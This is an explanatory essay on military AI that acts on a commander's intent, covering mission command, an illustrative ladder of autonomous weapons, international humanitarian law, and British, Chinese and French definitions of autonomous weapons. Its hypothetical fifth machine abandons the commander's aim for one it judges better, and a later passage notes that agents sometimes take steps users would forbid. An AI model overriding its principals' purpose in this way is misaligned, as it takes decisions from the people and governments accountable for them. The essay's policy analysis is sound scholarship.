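# Military AI that acts on a commander's intent, and the debate over meaningful human control

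## Background: from fixed instructions to a commander's intent

Military AI that acts on a commander's intent is software that is given the purpose of an operation instead of detailed instructions, and chooses how to achieve it. The purpose can range from guarding a road for one night to conducting a campaign. When such software controls weapons, it is a type of autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. United Nations documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system". Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much control people must keep over these weapons and whether existing law already requires it. They also disagree about whether a new rule should limit what the machine can do or what people do with it.

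### Mission command

A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines it, as all the American forces do, as a "clear and concise expression" of the operation's purpose and the military end state that the commander wants. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues report in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that Australian doctrine also includes the method. The statement should fit in a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the written order. Commander's intent is used with mission command, in which superiors set the purpose, resources and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve the purpose.

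The U.S. Army offers a letter of April 1864 as a model. Ulysses Grant, commanding the Union armies, told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, push into the interior and damage the enemy's war resources. He gave no plan of campaign and left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but asked him to send his own plan as early as possible. Sherman answered six days later, restating the purpose in his own words and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else. The exchange let Grant check that Sherman had understood him before the campaign began.

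The argument for commanding by intent is that no plan covers every event, and no one person is informed or quick enough to make every decision in a battle. Adolf von Schell, a German captain at the American infantry school in the 1930s, argued in a passage that Small Wars Journal reprints that only the commander on the ground can judge conditions correctly and act when they change. Communications also fail, and an officer who knows the steps of a plan but not its purpose can't adapt when one of those steps becomes impossible.

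The practice, known in German as Auftragstaktik, began in Prussia, though historians and soldiers disagree about when. The American manual traces it to the reformers who rebuilt the Prussian army after Napoleon beat it at Jena in 1806. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, a history from the Australian Army's research centre, dates it to 1858, when the Prince Regent ordered his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. Junior officers used this freedom in the wars of 1864 to 1871, sometimes to repair their superiors' mistakes. The so-called normal-tacticians wanted fixed, drilled procedures instead, because they doubted that an army could concentrate its fire while every junior officer improvised. The field manual of 1888 favoured independence, but the dispute continued into the next century.

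The German army's later use of the idea gives admirers of delegation less support. The same history summarises research by Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions of the Second World War, mostly in defensive fighting, and found little independent action among junior commanders. Their superiors could steer them closely by radio and by leading from the front. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Many senior commanders, by contrast, pursued operations of their own choosing and claimed to be following an order "to destroy the enemy". Good communications reduce the need to delegate, and a purpose that vague hardly limits the person who receives it.

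To guard against this, American doctrine calls for "disciplined" initiative. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation. They then propose a new course to the commander if there is time. If there isn't, they must act within the commander's intent and report afterwards. A commander who delegates authority in this way always remains responsible for what subordinates do. The rule assumes human subordinates, who answer to the commander for how they used their authority. A machine cannot answer for its actions, so critics fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

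Acting on a commander's intent is difficult even for people. In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, the American officer Lythgoe (2020) argues against delegating as much as possible, citing Israel's wars of 1956 and 1967. In 1956, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and a statement of intent. They failed to support one another and repeatedly fired on their own side. In 1967, division and corps commanders coordinated the brigades far more closely, with much better results. The two wars differed in more than command style, so the comparison alone does not prove the argument, but Lythgoe's explanation is plausible. An intent depends on a shared understanding of how the fight will go. As events depart from that understanding, subordinates who each act sensibly on it become less coordinated until someone updates it.

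Subordinates may not understand their commander's intent. In an experiment that Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods reported in 2000, company commanders received a battalion order containing the battalion commander's intent, and the researchers then changed the situation. The company commanders' actions matched that intent in 34 per cent of cases. Human performance can therefore be a low baseline for judging whether a machine can follow intent.

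Hepworth and colleagues, who want people to command such machines rather than control them, assess whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command. They answer "yes" for competence and risk acceptance. They answer "no" for mutual trust, because a commander may have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. For intent, mission orders, initiative and shared understanding they answer "yes and no", because simple tasks translate well but broad ones carry implications that a machine may miss. Their answers follow a 2020 assessment by Bunker, which predates the wide use of software that can read an order in ordinary prose, so the doubts about orders are now more dated than the "no" for trust.

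### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

The consequences of a subordinate misreading a purpose depend partly on how large the purpose is. Armies sort decisions into levels, which are described in the U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022). At the tactical level, forces plan and fight battles and engagements. An engagement may last only minutes, and a battle can last months. At the operational level, commanders design campaigns, choosing battles so that winning them serves a larger aim. At the strategic level, governments set the aims and use diplomacy, information and economic pressure along with force. American doctrine splits the strategic level into a national part and a part for each theatre, such as Europe.

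Holding a bridge tonight is a tactical matter. Whether the campaign needs that river line is an operational question, and whether to trade the far bank for a ceasefire is a strategic one. The U.S. Army treats the boundaries between these levels as conceptual, and some commanders work at more than one level. The level of a decision does not depend on the size of its consequences. A small drone that destroys the wrong bridge can wreck a negotiation even if it was never given a strategic choice.

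### Two senses of "strong AI"

A machine that could take over decisions at any of these levels would come close to strong AI, a term with two meanings. In the capability sense, strong AI can reason and act across any kind of task as a capable person can. Many now call this artificial general intelligence. The philosophical sense requires real understanding.

Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has a mind. To reject it, he imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, purely by their shapes. His answers come to look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does, because it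 has nothing he lacks. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. The argument has since had more opponents than supporters.

Searle's Chinese room argument is useful for thinking about weapons because of its premise that a system could behave as a person would without understanding anything. A planning program like Searle's room could receive an order and return a plan that any colonel would approve. Whether it understood the order would make no difference to the people on the bridge. A system could therefore behave as if it grasped a commander's intent whether or not Searle is right about minds, so the capability sense of "understanding" is the one that matters for what a weapon might do.

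One remaining worry is that a system may match a good officer in every exercise and still act differently from him in a situation nobody rehearsed. Searle stipulated that the answers from his Chinese room were always as good as a native speaker's. An army has no such guarantee, because it can only test a system in a finite number of exercises.

### One order, five machines

A company commander might be ordered to deny the enemy a river crossing until dawn, keep the bridge standing, and spare civilians. Five increasingly capable machines could each be given as much of that order as they can handle. The ladder below is an illustration, not an official scale. Real systems would straddle its rungs because, as Hepworth and colleagues note, autonomy is generally thought of as a spectrum.

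| Level | What the human specified | What the machine filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rule | A trigger: fire when anything over twenty tonnes uses the far approach road before dawn | The moment of firing |
| 2. Target profile inside a box | A list of enemy vehicle types, an area on the far bank, an end time | Which objects fit the list, and when to strike each |
| 3. Choice among approved tactics | A menu of tactics, with conditions for each | Which tactic to use, in what order, and when to switch |
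| 4. Plan made from the order | The order itself, the forces available, standing limits | What "deny" requires, the whole sequence of actions, the trade-offs |
| 5. Change to the campaign's aims | The larger aim that the crossing was meant to serve | Whether to hold the crossing at all, and what to pursue instead |

When a device follows a fixed rule, a person has already done all the interpreting. An engineer has turned "spare civilians" into a weight limit, though a loaded grain lorry will exceed it, and "keep the bridge standing" into a decision to lay the charges on the road rather than on the span. The device stores only the weight limit and none of the reasons for these choices.

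With a target profile, the machine takes over identifying the target. Its software compares sensor data with a stored description of, say, a bridge-laying tank, and fires on a match inside the box, even if the tank's crew is trying to surrender. The officer who drew the box never sees the particular vehicles. Under the most widely cited definition, which Hepworth and colleagues take from a US Defense Department directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This machine meets that definition without understanding the river or the war.

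The third machine can choose among four tactics: laying smoke over the water, jamming the enemy's radios, laying mines on the far approach, and firing on the lead vehicle to block the road. Officers have judged each tactic in advance as lawful and sensible under stated conditions, and they can test each one. Testing the combinations is harder, because four tactics, each used once, can be ordered in 24 ways, even before the timing is varied.

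At the fourth level, the machine has no menu of options and must decide what "deny" means. It might destroy the crossing force, delay it until morning, or convince the enemy commander that the far bank is mined. It must also rank parts of the order that conflict. If enemy tanks are halfway across at four in the morning, it may be impossible to stop them and keep the bridge, and the order gives neither goal priority. The machine must also account for limits the commander didn't state. Opening a weir upstream could flood the far approach without destroying the bridge or drowning anyone, but it could also contaminate the town's drinking water, which the commander would have forbidden if she had thought of it. A human captain knows such limits from training and shared experience, while a machine has them only if its makers put them in or its training happened to instil them.

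Grant's request to Sherman suggests requiring the machine to send the commander its plan before it acts, as a safeguard. This helps if someone has time to read the plan and the night goes roughly as expected. But if refugees fill the bridge at two o'clock while the enemy is jamming the radio, the commander will have approved a plan for a different situation, and the machine may be unable to send a new one.

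The fifth machine works out that the campaign would end sooner if the enemy crossed into a trap on the near bank, so it gives up the crossing. Mission command does not allow this, even if the machine's reasoning is excellent. Subordinates may use their initiative only within the commander's intent, and a captain who replaced the purpose with a better one would be making a decision that belongs to the general or the government. The U.S. Army holds that war must always serve policy, which political leaders set.

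The rungs do not correspond to the levels of war. A machine on the fourth rung could plan a platoon's operations for one night or an entire campaign, depending on the order it receives.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about control often focus on a person's role in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the system waits for someone to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attacks or can intervene once the system is running. A human on the loop has real control only if there is enough time to notice a mistake and stop the attack, and four seconds is not enough.

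Whether a person is in the loop is a poor guide to how much people have delegated. Nobody is in the loop when the weight-triggered charge goes off, yet the engineer made almost every decision. The fourth machine might submit every strike to an officer for approval. She would then be in the loop, but she would be approving single strikes within a plan the machine made, based on information the machine selected. She could refuse a strike but would have no easy way of knowing what other plans there were. The same goes for decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or plans to a person who formally decides. These systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, however much of the analysis they do. The degree of delegation also depends on what each approval covers, since one signature can release a single missile or all the missiles fired in a night.

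### The law of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack regardless of who or what carries it out. Three of its rules on choosing targets and means are set out in the 1977 protocol on international armed conflicts, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm would be excessive.

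These rules raise different issues for the five machines. The second machine partly applies the rule of distinction by matching shapes. Proportionality is harder to delegate because someone must judge the value of the military advantage, and the value of stopping one vehicle at three in the morning depends on what the crossing is for. An officer can make that judgement in advance for a small area and a few hours, but the fourth machine would make it while operating. The law's wording addresses the people who plan and decide on attacks, and states disagree about whether it already forbids leaving such a judgement to software.

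The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts specific types of weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

### Capability thresholds and control thresholds

A rule that restricts only some autonomous weapons needs a threshold. A capability threshold depends on what a system can do. For example, a state might ban weapons that can make their own plan from a statement of purpose. A control threshold depends on whether and how people control the system, as when a rule requires an informed person to approve every attack.

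Suppose one army deploys the fourth machine at the river and has an officer study and approve each strike, while another leaves the second machine in its box for three months with nobody watching. The capability rule bans only the first army's system, while the control rule bans only the second's.

Each kind of threshold can be evaded. A government can set a capability threshold just above anything it is building, and then support a ban that covers none of those systems. A control threshold depends on what operators do in the field, where outsiders seldom see it, and an operator's hurried click can be mistaken for considered approval.

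The two also overlap more than the definitions suggest. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier work to list four things that meaningful human control is usually said to require: operators with enough training and information, the means and the time to intervene, a system that testing has shown to be predictable and reliable, and a framework of accountability. Predictability is a property of the machine. An officer can predict fairly well what the weight-triggered charge will do, but much less well what the fourth machine will do, because it invents its own tactics. A strict enough rule about control may therefore exclude the fourth machine without mentioning its abilities.

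## The British definition: a weapon that understands higher-level intent

From 2011 until the early 2020s, the United Kingdom reserved "autonomous" for machines that could do roughly what a subordinate does under mission command. It called everything less capable "automated", however little people were involved in an attack. The British government used this definition to say which weapons it would not build.

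### The definition and its parts

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a March 2011 discussion paper on drones from the Ministry of Defence, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". The system uses this understanding and what it perceives around it to act "to bring about a desired state". It can choose a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". The ministry added that the system's overall activity would be predictable, though individual actions might not be. An automated system, by contrast, follows pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output.

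To understand intent, a machine must work from a purpose, such as "deny the enemy this crossing until dawn". An order to "attack any bridge-laying tank inside this box" only describes a target. Any missile with a sensor perceives its environment to some degree, but the ministry required more. In the next paragraph, it wrote that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need a human level of situational understanding.

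The last part, choosing a course of action without oversight, refers to what the machine is able to do. A drone that could plan its own attack would count as autonomous even if an officer supervised it throughout. Leaving a simpler drone unsupervised would not change its status as automated. The ministry concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development anywhere met this definition of autonomous. It expected future systems with very complex control rules to look autonomous, but wrote that people should still call them automated as long as someone could show that they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

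The 2011 paper was meant to start a debate and did not claim to express a consensus. In August 2017 the Ministry of Defence moved the definition, almost word for word, into formal doctrine in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The doctrine left out the paper's remark about self-awareness and added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapon systems and "no intention of developing them". The ministry wrote that such systems did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all".

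### The ministry's reasons

In 2011 the Ministry of Defence accepted that no definition would satisfy everyone. It wanted simple definitions that made clear the essential difference between automated and autonomous systems, which was largely about predictability. Legal responsibility for an attack rests with the last person to authorise it, which assumes that the weapon will behave as expected after the order. In 2017 the ministry complained of "inaccurate reporting and misleading debate", and warned that manufacturers often called a product autonomous when the armed forces would call it automated.

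This makes some sense. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, has an automatic mode because no sailor could react in time. If the same word covers both Phalanx and a machine able to plan a campaign, a commander learns very little about either from it.

But the ministry did not keep to the distinction. In its 2011 chapter on ethics, it called C-RAM, a version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, an autonomous weapon system. Elsewhere it judged that "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, citing data from the Brimstone and ALARM missile programmes. Both passages use "autonomous" in the ordinary engineering sense, to describe a weapon that operates by itself. Drone Wars UK (2011), a group that monitors military drones, pointed out within three weeks that the official definition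 differed substantially from the one many scientists used.

Under the definition in the 2011 paper, a drone could fire without human approval and still be "automated", because it would not need to understand anyone's intent. The Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises any attack. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, without asking anyone, would be "only a small technical step". This is the step that most worries campaigners. It would be legal if the control system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles of the law. In practice, the ministry thought those judgements would probably need artificial intelligence, which most estimates put between five and fifteen years away.

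Separately, the Ministry of Defence said in 2011 that it had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. In 2017 it promised that British weapons would always be under human control, but it explained that when a defensive weapon ran in automatic mode, the person who had set the limits of that mode provided the control.

### One loitering munition under two definitions

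A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target to dive into. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, describes the Israeli-made Harpy. Once launched, the Harpy needs no link to an operator. It surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It cannot fly beyond a set boundary or for longer than a set time, but it apparently cannot abort its attack if people unexpectedly come close to the radar.

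The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because after launch nobody picks the particular radar or approves the dive.

The Harpy fails every part of the British definition. Its operators give it a type of signal, a boundary and a time limit, but no purpose. If the commander wanted to capture one radar intact, the Harpy could not work that out. It detects little beyond the signal it is built to find, and its only real choice is when to dive and at which radar, so it counts as automated. The ministry did not count weapons of this kind as unmanned aircraft, because it excluded anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to be recovered.

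Britain has developed and bought loitering munitions. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the same inquiry in April 2023, describes Fire Shadow, a British model tested in the UK and Sweden between 2008 and 2011. Doubts about its reliability stopped a planned deployment to Afghanistan in 2012, and the ministry later cancelled it at a loss of £95 million. The armed forces have since ordered the American Switchblade 300, which fits in a backpack. Its maker says that a soldier must approve each strike and can call it off. If a software update removed the need for that approval, the Switchblade would become autonomous by the American definition but remain automated by the British one.

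Watts cautions that outsiders usually cannot verify what the operator of such a weapon does, so it is uncertain whether Fire Shadow would have been autonomous in the American sense. Phalanx is a clearer case. Royal Navy ships have carried it for decades, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Britain could therefore truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none, while operating one that was autonomous under the definition used by the United States, its closest ally. It could also keep adding such functions. In 2017 the ministry stated that its aim was "increasing automation, not autonomy".

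### The objections of 2017 and 2018

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, made the main objection as soon as the doctrine appeared. It argued in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that a pledge not to build machines that understand intent rules out only something that does not exist and may never exist. Weapons close to completion would use computers to choose targets repeatedly, and no designer would claim that those computers understood their operator. The pledge, it argued, did not restrict these weapons and drew attention away from them.

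The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar view in April 2018, after taking evidence from more than 200 witnesses over ten months. It warned, as quoted by Army Technology, that without an agreed definition Britain could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". The committee wanted Britain's definition to match or resemble the one used by the rest of the world, and asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree on it within eight months.

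Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who gave evidence to the committee, told Army Technology that the ministry had taken a non-technical meaning of "autonomous", related to free will. Roboticists use the word for a robot that has sensors and is controlled by a computer program. By requiring awareness, Sharkey argued, the ministry gave the impression that such weapons were "unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever". His argument slightly overstates the 2017 wording, which had dropped self-awareness and required the machine to understand someone else's intent. But he was right that the definition was too demanding to apply to any weapon then in prospect.

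Regardless of the definition, the ministry's lawyers had to review automated weapons, and the law of armed conflict governed their use. Matt Hancock, the minister who appeared before the committee, thought existing law was sufficient for future weapons too. On that view, setting a high threshold for calling a weapon autonomous does little harm. Article 36 replied that the government had never explained how much human control the law requires. The definition's clearest drawback was diplomatic, since at the UN talks Britain used "autonomous weapon" to mean something different from what most of the states it was negotiating with meant.

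Ministers could have defended the British definition better by pointing out that states may find it easier to renounce a weapon before anyone has built it, and that the definition described the machine many people fear most. Its weakness was that it came with no comparable rule for simpler weapons.

### From understanding to human involvement

Ministers rejected calls to change the definition in April 2018, but officials loosened it the following month. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) examines an annex to the Ministry of Defence paper *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018). The annex separates three uses of "autonomy". In technical use, even a simple mechanical device can be autonomous. In ethics and law, the word implies agency, which no machine would have for the foreseeable future, and the ministry placed its official definition in this category. The third use, which the annex describes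 as more useful, treats autonomy as a relative ability to accomplish a task, to be balanced against direct human control. Article 36 welcomed this and advised the government to work out what control people must keep over each attack before adopting a new definition.

The Ministry of Defence took roughly that route in June 2022. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* drops the requirement that a machine understand intent and instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision would satisfy this rule, and so might "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry's example is a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react.

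In 2022 the ministry also repeated, in nearly identical words, its 2017 pledge that Britain has no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them. The pledge had originally ruled out machines with a certain ability, but it now ruled out weapons without a certain kind of human involvement.

The Harpy can also pass the new test, because someone sets its boundary, its time limit and the signals it will attack, and the ministry decides whether that is enough in the context. The 2017 pledge would have ruled out a machine that plans its own operation from a commander's order. Under the 2022 policy, a commander who gives such a machine an order and some standing limits has arguably set its operational parameters. A strict official could still refuse it, because the policy also requires people to understand their systems and exercise judgement over the outcomes, but its ability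 to plan no longer excludes it. The ministry's AI strategy, published the same month, includes a five-step scale of autonomy, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. The top step is a system that "makes independent decisions within human-defined goals", which is close to what the 2017 doctrine called autonomous.

UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that British members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the end of what they called a "sci-fi-esque" framing, but objected that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy set no limits on how long or how widely a weapon may search, and did not require operators to know what would trigger an attack. It also did not say whether a machine may identify and fire on people.

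The Ministry of Defence withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with a general publication on air power. According to Watts, the November 2022 edition of that publication still denied any intention of developing "armed autonomous aircraft systems".

### The refusal to define

A second Lords committee, set up to study AI in weapon systems, asked again for a definition in December 2023. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement.

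The UK government declined to adopt any definition. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024), it argued that existing law already prohibits the outcomes the peers feared. It also thought that others would use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Finally, it objected that the proposed wording classified systems by what they could do and ignored the controls on them, so a weapon whose autonomous functions were locked off might fall under a ban because of its "underlying system potential".

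The last argument is a serious objection to any capability threshold, including the one Britain had used for a decade. The argument about a treaty is weaker, because a definition does not commit a state to a ban. The United States has had a definition since 2012 without supporting a ban. Enemark and Watts had both urged Britain to move closer to the American wording.

The UK Government explained its own test more fully than in 2022. The test counts human involvement over a system's whole life, from design, testing and training to the targeting process and the investigation of what happened. The machine may have more freedom in a battle at sea or in fast air defence than in a city. People remain accountable throughout. Counting the whole life takes into account that designers shape what a weapon does, but it also makes the test hard to fail, since every weapon has designers, testers and someone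 who launches it.

The Conservative government that wrote the reply lost office in July 2024, leaving Britain with a commitment to human control but no official definition of an autonomous weapon. The armed forces also no longer use "autonomy" only in its restricted sense. The Royal Air Force's *RAF Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* states a "clear intent to further develop autonomy" and describes the technologies as "ready now".

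### The old definition and the AI agents of 2026

In 2011 the ministry forecast artificial intelligence within five to fifteen years, a period that ends in 2026. AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools, now carry out long tasks from short instructions. Someone might tell an agent to find out why an online shop is losing orders and fix the problem. The agent can read the records, identify a likely cause, and plan a fix without being given a list of solutions to choose from. It can then change the code, test it, and revise the plan if the test fails.

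Such an agent's behaviour meets much of the old definition. It works from a purpose towards a desired state, and it chooses a course of action without depending on supervision. Perception is harder, because the shop's records reach the agent as text, whereas a machine at a river crossing would have to interpret smoke, darkness, jammed signals and people trying to deceive it. Skill with the records is poor evidence of human-level situational understanding at the crossing. An agent of 2026 can therefore meet the "higher-level intent" test when it plans from written orders and reports, but its ability to meet the whole definition while controlling a weapon would still need to be shown.

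The clause on predictability causes a different problem. Agents sometimes follow an instruction literally and miss its point, or take a step that the user would have forbidden. If predictable overall activity is a condition of autonomy, an agent that often strays from its commander's intent is not autonomous, so the 2017 pledge would permit it while ruling out an agent that follows intent well. The clause makes more sense as an expectation about autonomous systems than as a condition.

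Agents do not fit the "automated" category either, because its definition assumes that anyone who knows a system's rules can predict its output. A language model's developers have all of its weights, but they usually still have to run the model to find out what it will do. A drone controlled by such a model could fall between the two British categories.

### Two readings of "understanding"

The ministry's texts support two readings of what it means for a machine to understand an order. The first is that a machine understands an intent if it acts as a competent subordinate would across a wide range of situations. The 2011 paper fits this reading where it describes responses "indistinguishable from" those of a manned aircraft. The second is that understanding is an inner state that behaviour cannot guarantee. The same paper also fits this reading, because it predicts automated systems "broadly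 capable of the same levels of functionality as self-aware autonomous systems". If both kinds of system can do the same things but only one is autonomous, the difference must lie in something other than behaviour. The 2018 annex also leans towards the second reading, since it refers to agency.

The behavioural reading suits a rule about weapons better, because behaviour is what harms people and testers can examine it. Its weakness is that a machine can pass every test and still fail in a situation unlike any of them. Someone who favours the inner reading will attribute such a failure to a lack of understanding, but testers can search for it without deciding whether machines have minds, because it shows up in behaviour. A legal reviewer would have no way to examine a difference in understanding that no test could reveal.

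Had Britain kept its definition and applied it according to how systems behave, the 2017 pledge would have begun to matter about now. The ministry could have continued to buy Harpy-like weapons and drones that choose among tactics officers have approved. It would have had to break the pledge or change the definition to develop an armed system that turns a commander's order into its own plan, even with an officer watching. China's criteria for unacceptable weapons would also exempt many of the simpler systems Britain could have bought, but partly for a different reason, because they cover a weapon only if nobody can stop it once it has started.

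If "understanding" means an inner mental state, the pledge might never have excluded any weapon. Officials could have cited Searle's argument that a computer only manipulates symbols to call any machine automated rather than autonomous, even one that planned whole campaigns. A minister who was more sceptical about machine minds would have applied the pledge to fewer weapons. The British definition put machines that act on orders without understanding them in the less restricted category, even though they seem to need closer human control than machines that understand, and cannot be held responsible for what they do.

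## China and France: bans that cover only full autonomy

China and France, like Britain under its old definition, have offered to give up a kind of weapon that no army has yet fielded. China would ban only weapons that combine five characteristics. An ethics committee in the French defence ministry asks whether a weapon can change the limits its commanders set. Neither test depends on whether the machine understands its orders.

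### China's list of 2018

In April 2018 China submitted a position paper to the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reproduce its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which has five characteristics:

- Lethality: the system carries enough payload, and has the means, to kill.
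- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the device has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: by interacting with its environment, the device learns on its own and expands its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

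A few days later, Chinese delegates told the experts that they wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week. But according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of such weapons, so states could go on developing them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The position paper only asked states to consider fully how general legal norms apply and, as Lawfare pointed out, did not support a ban.

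The Chinese military had earlier used a much wider definition. In 2011 it described a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, a description that would include many loitering munitions.

### The 2022 paper: unacceptable and acceptable weapons

Under the 2018 list, a weapon that lacked any one of the five characteristics was arguably not a lethal autonomous weapon system. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses nearly the same list to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. China proposed a two-tier approach in which states would prohibit these weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Simpler weapons could now count as autonomous and come under some rules.

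China bases its argument on what it calls the killing chain, which runs from observation through orientation and decision to action. A weapon can be autonomous at one of these stages without being indiscriminate. In China's view, a reconnaissance drone that flies itself raises no humanitarian concern because its autonomy plays no part in killing. China therefore argued that a general ban would weaken countries' legitimate defences. It also wanted diplomats to distinguish offensive from defensive systems, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people.

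Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Each country would choose its own measures to ensure this.

Some weapons fit neither category. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, apparently cannot abort its dive, so it fails the requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But it is not unacceptable either, because it attacks only certain signals and does not learn. A strict reader could conclude that no one may use it, while a lenient reader would reply that China proposed to prohibit only the unacceptable class. Gerald Mako takes the lenient view in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), arguing that a weapon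 that fails to meet even one of the five criteria for the unacceptable class may be autonomous as long as people have some "appropriate" involvement. The wording favours Mako's reading, since the only legal instrument China suggested was for weapons "with all of the five characteristics".

### How cumulative criteria shrink a ban

If a ban applies only to weapons that meet every criterion on a list, adding a criterion can only shrink the set of banned weapons or leave it unchanged. If half of all designs had each of the five characteristics, and the characteristics were independent, only one design in 32 would have all five. Real characteristics are not independent, so the true share could be larger or smaller, but it cannot exceed the share of designs with the rarest characteristic.

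China wrote that its list should "include but not limited to" these five characteristics. That phrase could narrow the ban, because a sixth required characteristic would exempt even more weapons. In most legal lists, such a phrase widens the rule.

Three imaginary weapons show the effect. The first is a loitering munition like the Harpy, which dives on one type of radar and cannot be recalled. The second is a group of drones that hunts enemy vehicles and improves its tactics in flight beyond what its designers expected, but its commander can recall it. The third is a system that hunts and learns in the same way and that nobody can stop, though it reliably tells tanks from ambulances. The table lists evolution before indiscriminate killing, since the order does not affect the result.

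| Criterion added | Loitering munition | Drone group with recall | Learning system nobody can stop | Weapons still banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No human intervention during the task | Yes | Yes, unless the commander recalls it | Yes | 3 |
| No way to terminate | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Evolution beyond expectation | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No | 0 |

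The learning system is closest to what people fear about autonomous weapons, but China's ban exempts it because the ban covers only systems that also kill regardless of target. The rule of distinction already forbids using any weapon that way, so a ban limited to use, as China proposed in 2018, would prohibit almost nothing that is legal now.

China's proposed ban is narrow mainly because its list of characteristics is joined by "and", so a weapon must have all of them to be banned. If a lethal weapon operating without human intervention were banned for having any one of the other three characteristics, all three weapons in the table would be illegal. The munition would be illegal because nobody can stop it, and the drone group because it evolves. With that change, China's proposal would be one of the stricter ones.

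The termination criterion is also easy to avoid. If a manufacturer added a stop command, the ban would no longer cover the weapon, even if the enemy usually jammed the signal or nobody was watching. Hepworth and colleagues call the 2018 criteria "technologically and logically implausible". Whether they are logically implausible is debatable. A machine that kills regardless of target has no reason to learn whom to attack, but it could still learn to hide or to move faster, so the five characteristics are an odd combination but don't contradict each other.

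### France: who may change the mission

The French government has renounced fully autonomous weapons since 2013, when it started the international debate on them. In 2016 it described them as future systems that would have no communication or control link to the chain of command and would probably learn by themselves and be unpredictable. By 2019 its diplomats instead defined a fully autonomous system as one able to define or alter the framework of its mission without human validation, and to use lethal force without any human control or oversight.

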